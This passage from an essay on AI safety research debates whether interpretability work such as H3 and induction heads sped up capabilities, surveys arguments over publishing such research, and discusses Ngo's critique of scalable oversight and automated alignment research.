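*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about H3, doubted that the paper would bring powerful AI much closer, because its type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the best available. A commenter added that no improvement inspired by interpretability had yet held up in larger models. That now looks a little too confident. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later co-wrote the paper on Mamba, a state space model tested on a similar induction puzzle, and companies including AI21 and Nvidia have released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Induction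 heads probably deserve only a small share of the credit, since this line of research began before anyone had described them.

### Whether to publish

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in April 2023. They knew of two capability papers that had drawn on induction heads, and both research teams had confirmed it. They thought interpretability had otherwise contributed very little to capabilities. They recommended deciding case by case. In their view, a researcher who has found one more circuit can publish it freely, but one with a basic insight into how networks learn should first show it to a few trusted people, because nobody can take a paper back once it is on the internet.

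They also collected sharply differing opinions from other researchers. Neel Nanda, a lead author on the induction heads paper, wanted a large and open field. He thought newcomers worried far too much about doing harm, and that research too dangerous to publish was usually not worth doing. Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had been harmless only because it was still so bad. In his view, aligning a powerful AI would require understanding a language model well enough to write something as good as GPT-2 by hand, and anyone who understood that much could probably build a much better one. Stephen Casper, who led the survey of RLHF's problems, pointed out that RLHF was already changing the world and that these questions applied to other research besides interpretability.

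*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, published a few weeks earlier, took a position close to Bushnaq's. It praised the field and suggested that researchers weren't yet near any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. But it predicted that they would come across such insights before they had learned enough to make AI safe, and urged them to start working in private before that point.

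The strongest reply came from a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, who thought the argument treated interpretability as a search for one big idea. Interpretability might instead progress the way cars and software have, through thousands of small improvements by people using the same tools, in which case secrecy would badly slow the safety work. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner over five years if everyone could easily look inside their models. People generally state this trade-off less clearly, although both the six months and the benefit are guesses.

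In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter argued that publishing helps safety on balance because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. Another noted that university courses often assign Chris Olah's interpretability work, and took this as a sign that it makes people better engineers. The first commenter thought courses used it because it was interesting and well presented. The two discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's work would be among the ten readings good machine-learning engineers most recommend, but couldn't agree on the odds. Someone could still survey engineers, which would be more informative about interpretability's everyday influence than further argument about H3.

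Interpretability therefore received a lot of scrutiny relative to how little it had contributed to capabilities. But the scrutiny came mostly from people who liked the research and wanted to avoid a mistake. Nobody accused Olah's team of starting a race, the way Mallaby accused the people who scaled up GPT-2. There seems to have been no similar discussion about process supervision, even though OpenAI published its step labels only a month after Hobbhahn and Chan's post.

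### Automating alignment research

In the recent *What just happened?*, Ngo criticises two ongoing lines of research whose effects nobody can yet see. One is oversight of tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether an essay makes a good argument. Developers can train reasoning models on mathematics because a program can mark the answers, and Ngo thinks the lack of such a check in other areas might be the next big obstacle to progress. He expects researchers to develop oversight good enough to produce training data for current models but not to supervise much more capable ones. Companies would then get most of the benefit, and the original safety problem would remain.

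Ren and colleagues had included a similar argument in their 2024 paper, describing scalable oversight as research on a capabilities bottleneck that developers would reach later. They listed it among the "dubious intuitive arguments" that they thought researchers should replace with measurements. But their measurements can't settle whether an oversight method produces useful training data. GPQA's high correlation shows only that more capable models answer its questions better. To test an oversight method, researchers need to train a model with it and see what improves.

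Ngo also criticises the attempt to automate alignment research, which he says Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year. Reading papers, writing code and running experiments are much the same whether the goal is a safer model or a stronger one, so he expects this work to speed up AI self-improvement much more than its supporters think. He can easily imagine that such a programme would have invented reasoning models if it had begun a few years earlier. Supporters reply that they can make a difference where safety and capabilities research require different skills. Ngo promises to answer that argument in a later essay.

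Anthropic could test this now by comparing a model before and after training meant to improve its alignment research. Both versions would do two sets of tasks, finding hidden faults in another AI system and making a small model train faster. If the model improves as much at speeding up training as at finding faults, Ngo is right about the overlap, and the supporters need another reason to think safety will gain more than capabilities. If it improves only at finding faults, the skills are more separable than he believes. Either result would be more useful if Anthropic announced beforehand what it would stop doing after a bad one.
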